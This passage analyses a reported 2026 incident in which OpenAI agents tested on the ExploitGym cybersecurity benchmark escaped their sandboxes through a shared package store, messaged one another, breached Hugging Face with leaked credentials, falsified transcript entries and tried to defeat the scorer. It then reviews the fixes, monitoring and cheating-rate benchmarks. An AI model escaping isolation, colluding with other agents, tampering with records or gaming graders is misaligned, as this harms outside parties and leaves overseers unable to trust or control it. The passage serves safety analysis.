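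In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

METR's cases mostly stayed inside the test environment, but in July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents got out of theirs. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a specified weakness to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The flag is the measurement, and the intended quantity is the agent's skill at using that weakness.

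*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning.

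Much of the trouble started with tasks that nobody could solve. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, although it wasn't meant to include impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An agent with an impossible task gets no reward for honest work, so it has even less to lose by cheating than the cold-store robot with the old compressor.

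Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without breaking into anything. They could have submitted it and received full marks. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts for how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents tried for days to defeat this check, which OpenAI hadn't implemented.

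According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there and learn from them how the scorer worked, which would mean they were preparing to tamper with the reward process. OpenAI says the models were looking for solutions to their tasks, which would be cheating but not tampering with the reward process. The account from Wijk and colleagues fits the agents' recorded reasoning better, since many of the agents were already confident that their task had no solution.

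The agents also tampered with records of their own actions. Roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained false entries about which command an agent had run or what it had returned. All the examples they found were small tests, but the agents had developed the technique to fake a legitimate success. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

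OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. That is hard to reconcile with the false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, unless the graders and monitors use a different record.

### Habit, planning and other agents

The agents' reasoning and behaviour give mixed evidence in the dispute over whether trained systems plan for reward. They discussed the scorer constantly, worked out what it might check and looked for ways around it, much as Cohen and colleagues predicted an advanced agent would. Some of their behaviour fits that prediction less well. A number of agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task but would give the others useful information, which an agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do.

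Many of the volunteers had little to lose, however, because some had almost used up their computing budget and others had already seen the flag by illegitimate means and assumed the scorer would disqualify them. Agents also joined the attack although they recognised it was outside their task, partly because they thought the group's research would be useful and partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and thinks this training carried over to channels it had never approved.

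OpenAI's review of earlier training also suggests that rewards reinforced forbidden behavior. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the hidden original, copied it and received a reward. Another had to set the time of a post on a test website to a particular value, which the interface didn't allow. It gained control of the underlying system, changed the time and also received a reward. Over one training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed their environment in forbidden ways more and more often. Some may first have done this by chance, but by July the research model could plan such actions in detail.

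### How the isolation failed

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment without direct access to the internet. To let agents install software, OpenAI connected the sandboxes to a shared internal store of software packages. Agents could use this store in ways nobody had accounted for, leaving notes for one another and exploiting previously unknown flaws to reach the internet. There they found login details that other people had accidentally exposed, some of which gave them access to Hugging Face.

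OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents had been leaving each other notes since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the package store. They took the store offline, closed the route the agents had used and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another route. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended.

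The staff who closed the first route treated a general problem as an isolated one. The agents had tasks they couldn't complete, plenty of time and a way to share discoveries, so after one route was closed they still had reason to look for another. A designer who checks the six conditions behind the secure feedback assumption one at a time makes the same mistake.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and removed the package store from the agents' environment. It first blocked all outgoing network connections, then allowed a short list of approved destinations. High-risk code must now run in a virtual machine with two independent layers of network control, so a single flaw should no longer let an agent out.

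These measures limit what agents can do, while others help detect problems. OpenAI has extended automatic monitoring of its models' reasoning to training and evaluation, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. It says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about cheating. They looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions, but Wijk and colleagues noticed that they seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning.

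That could change if training penalised what the models write. METR credits OpenAI with avoiding such training so as not to give models a reason to hide their intentions. But OpenAI also plans to use more reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour during training. Agents could learn to evade these reward models, as one agent learned to evade the detector in REALab. How well the new measures avoid this problem depends largely on whether OpenAI keeps its monitors separate from its rewards.

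Instructions may help more than they did in METR's 2025 tests. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task when they had the instructions and software that customers use. The research tests had used much lighter instructions. A long set of rules about staying within bounds may work better than one sentence about the designer's intentions, or newer models may follow instructions better. The two results involve different models, tasks and kinds of cheating, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

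### What the published rates depend on

Estimates of how often such models cheat vary by model and by test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports results from CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The cheating rates were 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Google's Gemini and 78% for xAI's Grok. On a different test, run by the security company Gray Swan, the hacking rates were 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's news report *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

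The same Claude model cheats almost three times as often in one test as in the other. Both figures could be right, because the tests use different tasks and may define cheating differently, much as METR could get 11.3 or 270 hours from the same attempts. Comparisons between models within one test are more informative, and in both tests Claude Opus 5.5 cheats far less often than Google's models. Neither figure estimates how often the model would falsify a thermometer reading. CheatBench also covers shortcuts that involve no tampering, such as finding an answer key or copying others' work.

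The figures from the Hugging Face incident depend on what OpenAI logged and which logs it handed over. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and the investigators mainly studied transcripts of those that used the message board. The 7% with falsified entries is therefore a share of the agents most involved in cheating. It may also be too low, because subtle falsification is harder to detect and the search missed some cases the investigators knew about from other evidence.

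The search covered far too much text for three people to read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that these copies made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The researchers didn't catch any copy lying, but they doubt they would have noticed.

Companies also control what outside reviewers can see and publish. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could examine, which excluded the improvised message boards of May and the agents' later break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems. It could also remove non-public information from their report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part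 of it, although it made no redactions. METR warns readers not to treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

Wijk and colleagues add that they were aware harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their editorial decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A company that keeps few logs and admits no outside investigators will have fewer recorded incidents than OpenAI, regardless of how its agents behave. The same caution applies to the cooling controllers, because the companies and researchers that built them also wrote the reports about them.

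A fall in reported incidents could also mean that models have learned to avoid detection, which is why METR says it could become more concerned if later models show far fewer faults like those of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse.
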